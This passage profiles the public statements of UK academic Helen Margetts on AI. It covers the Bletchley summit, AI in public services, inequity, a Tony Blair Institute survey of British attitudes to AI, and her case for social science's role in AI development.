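In 2025 Margetts discussed public services in *AI and Public Services*, an episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics, and democracy on a panel at the Constitution Unit, a research centre at University College London. She also took part in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Why social sciences matter in the age of AI* (2025). She may have brought up the safety report at one of these events, but the published descriptions don't list it as a topic. Readers have to infer her views on AI risk from what she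 has said about other subjects.

### The Bletchley summit

Margetts made her fullest comments on AI safety on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. She was one of very few academics who attended the first day, and she arrived with low hopes because of the summit's "narrow focus" on existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Her own research was about using AI to improve government and democracy while keeping citizens safe, and she thought frontier AI would make those issues more pressing.

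The day partly won Margetts over. She called the new safety institutes and the agreement to cooperate on model testing "definite progress". She noticed that delegates agreed they needed common measurements and standards, but between them wanted at least eight different international organisations to take the lead. She objected to speakers who kept repeating that science fiction had become science fact, and was uncomfortable that the prime minister had put questions to Elon Musk "and not the other way around".

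Margetts took no position on existential risk itself. She wrote that, whatever people think of it, researchers should study how likely it is and what it would do, as they have with earlier controversial technologies. The International AI Safety Report treats loss of control similarly, describing the disagreement among experts without trying to settle it.

Her views differ more from the report's on scope. She praised that week's US executive order on AI because it covered all types of AI and the risks that already worried people, such as bias, online safety and a lack of accountability. The report covers only general-purpose AI, and by 2026 it no longer had a section on bias. There is no public record of whether she argued against the narrower scope.

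### Inequity and public services

By August 2025 Margetts was writing mainly about how the British government could use AI. She wrote the sponsored LabourList article *From passports to policymaking* (2025) with Cosmina Dorobantu, who had co-directed the Turing Institute's public policy programme with her. They advise officials not to automate whole services at once, because such projects often suffer from poor design and public backlash. A passport application, for example, consists of many small steps, such as validating a photo or cross-checking the text on a form. Central government completes about a billion steps like these a year, and they think AI has very high potential to automate 120 million of them.

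This is sensible advice because small steps are easier to test than a whole service, but the volume is still a problem. If AI got one check in a thousand wrong, 120 million checks a year would produce 120,000 mistakes. If several departments rented the same model, many of those mistakes could have a single cause, the kind of shared failure that worried Bengio and the writing group in 2025.

Dorobantu and Margetts worry more about fairness, calling inequity "the most feared harm" of AI. They point to surveys in which people with low incomes or poor digital access see fewer benefits in AI and have more concerns. They want the government to build its digital inclusion plans into its AI plans. Margetts made the same argument that autumn in Pearson's *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*, an interview for the *Political Quarterly*. She said that people with the skills,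 connection and money for the best models will tend to see an opportunity, while people without them are more likely to view every use of AI negatively.

In the same interview, Margetts expected AI to take over "bits of people's jobs" more often than whole jobs, and any job losses to come much later. Her example was doctors and nurses, who spend much of their time on paperwork they did not train for. Her view is plausible for nurses but less reassuring for clerks. If AI does a fifth of the work of ten clerks, an employer can cut two posts without automating anyone's whole job. Margetts accepts that lower-paid workers are less likely to get retraining. She did not discuss young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, whose employment fell in some of the studies that Bengio and colleagues cite.

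Her public remarks come closest to the report when she discusses opacity and accountability. Anyone can scrutinise the rules in a rules-based system, she said, but a system that learns from data is "like a black box". If a chatbot gives her bad legal advice, the fault might lie with the company that built the chatbot, the one that deployed it or the one that developed the underlying language model. Britain's nearly 100 regulators all have to deal with questions like this.

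This is also why she dislikes the phrase "algorithmic governance". A bureaucracy already runs on rules of the form "if this, then that", so in her view a system that finds patterns in data is less algorithmic than the officials it assists. The distinction matters to citizens because someone refused bail under a rule can argue that the rule doesn't apply to them, but it is much harder to argue with a risk score.

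Pearson asked what Alan Turing would have made of AI today. Margetts guessed that he would be pleased by the interest but find "the wilder discussions of AI utopia and dystopia" muddying, and that he would want people to aim AI at specific problems, as he did with the Enigma code. Her answer suggests that she finds much of the talk about extreme risks unhelpful, though it isn't a dismissal of the risks themselves, since she had called for research on them after Bletchley.

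### What the British public thinks of AI

*What the UK Thinks About AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper with Margetts as one of three guest authors, came out on 22 September 2025. A footnote cites the first full safety report for the uncontroversial point that AI capabilities keep advancing. This is the only direct link to the safety report in her public writing that year.

Ipsos surveyed 3,727 UK adults aged 16 and over between 30 May and 4 June. It recruits its panel at random by post and gives devices and data to members without internet access. An ordinary online survey would have missed the people Margetts worries about most.

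| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| See AI as more of a risk for the UK economy | 39% |
| See AI as more of an opportunity for the UK economy | 20% |
| See AI as a risk for national security | 59% |
| Name lack of trust in AI content as a barrier to using it | 38% |
| Workers who use generative AI in their job at least weekly | 23% |
| Weekly users at work who see AI as a risk to society | 26% |
| Workers who had not used it in the past year and see AI as a risk to society | 56% |

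Weekly users were 20% more likely than others to see AI as an opportunity for society, even after the institute controlled for age, gender, income and other factors. The institute acknowledges that people who already like AI are also more likely to use it, and warns that its results aren't evidence that any particular policy would work. It also cites surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute in which concern about AI grew between 2022–23 and 2024–25 while more people were trying it, so familiarity alone evidently doesn't produce trust.

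People also judge each use of AI separately. In earlier Ipsos polling, 66% were comfortable with AI analysing traffic to improve journeys, but only 10% were comfortable with AI using people's political preferences to target them with political content. This microtargeting was the use the public liked least, and it added very little persuasive power in Margetts's own experiments. People can reasonably object to a campaign profiling them whether or not the message works.

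The paper has five proposals for the government:

- Ministers should talk about concrete benefits, such as faster medical appointments, instead of efficiency.
- Departments should test AI in real services, judge it by users' experience and publish the results.
- Existing regulators should get more money and expertise, since the £10 million allocated so far is not enough.
- Workers should get practical training, designed with employers and unions, that covers AI's risks as well as its uses.
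- The public should have more chances to see AI at work, through open days, a national discovery centre and broadcast lectures.

Published evaluations and stronger regulators would give people reasons to trust AI. Open days and lectures would mostly tell people about AI. They are worth doing but won't help much if the services are bad.

In the paper's Oxford announcement, *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* (Margetts and Mökander, 2025), Margetts says that people's enthusiasm for AI is closely tied to whether they trust public bodies to oversee it. She appears to be drawing on a 30-country Ipsos survey in the paper, which found more excitement about AI in countries where people trust the government to regulate it. Her co-author Jakob Mökander, the institute's director of science and technology policy, says that AI must "work for them, not happen to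 them" and that governments have a legitimate role in building healthy public attitudes.

Margetts also says in the announcement that 26% of respondents use AI tools weekly. That figure is not in the paper, which gives 23% for weekly use at work among people with jobs and 19% for weekly use in private life among all adults. Her number may combine the two. She also says half of respondents had used the tools in the past year, which the paper supports, but a few lines later the announcement contradicts her by stating that more than half had not.

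### Should social science shape AI?

On 29 September 2025 Dorobantu and Margetts published *Why AI needs social science*. They argue that AI is about humans, so people who study humans and their institutions should help shape it, alongside computer scientists. They also think AI can transform social science as it has the natural sciences. *AI, technology and society*, an LSE panel discussion in November 2025, gives more of the reasoning. The most advanced models learn from trillions of tokens (small pieces of text) that record how people communicate and behave, and these models in turn change how people live and work.

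*Field Theory* (2026), an essay in the American journal *Daedalus*, makes a similar case. It adds that social scientists are good at finding the history behind things that look unprecedented, and at focusing on the people a new technology affects most. Social scientists have an interest in concluding that the world needs more social science, so their agreement is weak evidence for it.

Few people would deny that social scientists should study AI's effects, but the claim that they should help to build it is harder to defend. Models learn from human writing, but engineers have improved them enormously with more data and computing power and no theory of society. A better argument is that developers have to make social choices, such as whose preferences to train a model on and when persuasion becomes manipulation. Margetts's experiments are a good example of what social scientists can add. She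 and her colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate, which a developer who measured only how far users changed their minds would have missed.

A university can publish a result like that, but only the developer can change the model. Farrell (2026) says in *How should social science think about AI?* that AI labs also increasingly shape academic research. Using AI as a research tool could make researchers more dependent on the labs, because they would need the labs' products to do their work, including their work on the labs. Working with government is one way around the problem. Margetts co-wrote her largest persuasion study with several people who worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which developers have more reason to listen to than a university department.

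LSE appointed Margetts in June 2026 to turn its Data Science Institute into a Global Institute for Technology and Society, with Dorobantu as co-director. LSE wants the new institute to "place the social sciences at the centre of AI development". Margetts said this meant "bringing social science insight directly into how AI is developed", as well as studying AI's effects and using it for research. The first of these depends most on other people's cooperation, and the announcement names no AI company that has agreed to take part. Margetts is also finishing a book, *AI and Digital Era Governance*, about how digital change affects what governments can do.

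Her statement of 22 June appears to be her latest public comment on AI. She seems to have made none in the second half of 2026.

### Benefits and policy advice

Margetts pays much more attention than the report does to what AI could do for democracy and government. On 28 January 2026, days before the second full report came out, she gave a talk at Cambridge called *AI and the Democratic Information Environment*. In the abstract, she lists dangers that researchers have raised, including highly personalised content, disinformation, polarisation and falling trust in institutions. She then points to emerging evidence that generative AI can improve democratic interaction, citing Costello and colleagues among others. The interim report had used their experiment with conspiracy believers to warn how persuasive a chatbot can be. A chatbot can talk people out of a false belief or into one, and the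 report, as a review of risks, focuses on the second.

She also gives policy advice, which the report's writers are not allowed to do. Some of it is openly political. LabourList is a Labour news site, and she discussed the article at the party's conference. The Tony Blair Institute paper ends by linking trust in AI to Labour's ability to defeat populists at the next election. Advisers may give such advice elsewhere, but it does not have the report's backing.

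Even the advice Margetts writes with others isn't always a reliable guide to her views. In its paper, the institute calls Britain's approach, in which each regulator handles AI in its own sector, "sound" and opposes a single all-encompassing AI bill. In her interview with Pearson, published at about the same time, Margetts said that AI affects everything at once but has distinct implications in each sector, so "you need a combination of the UK and EU approaches". The EU's approach is a single AI law. She may mean shared expertise and standards across regulators, which the institute also supports, but her answer leaves more room for central legislation than the paper does.
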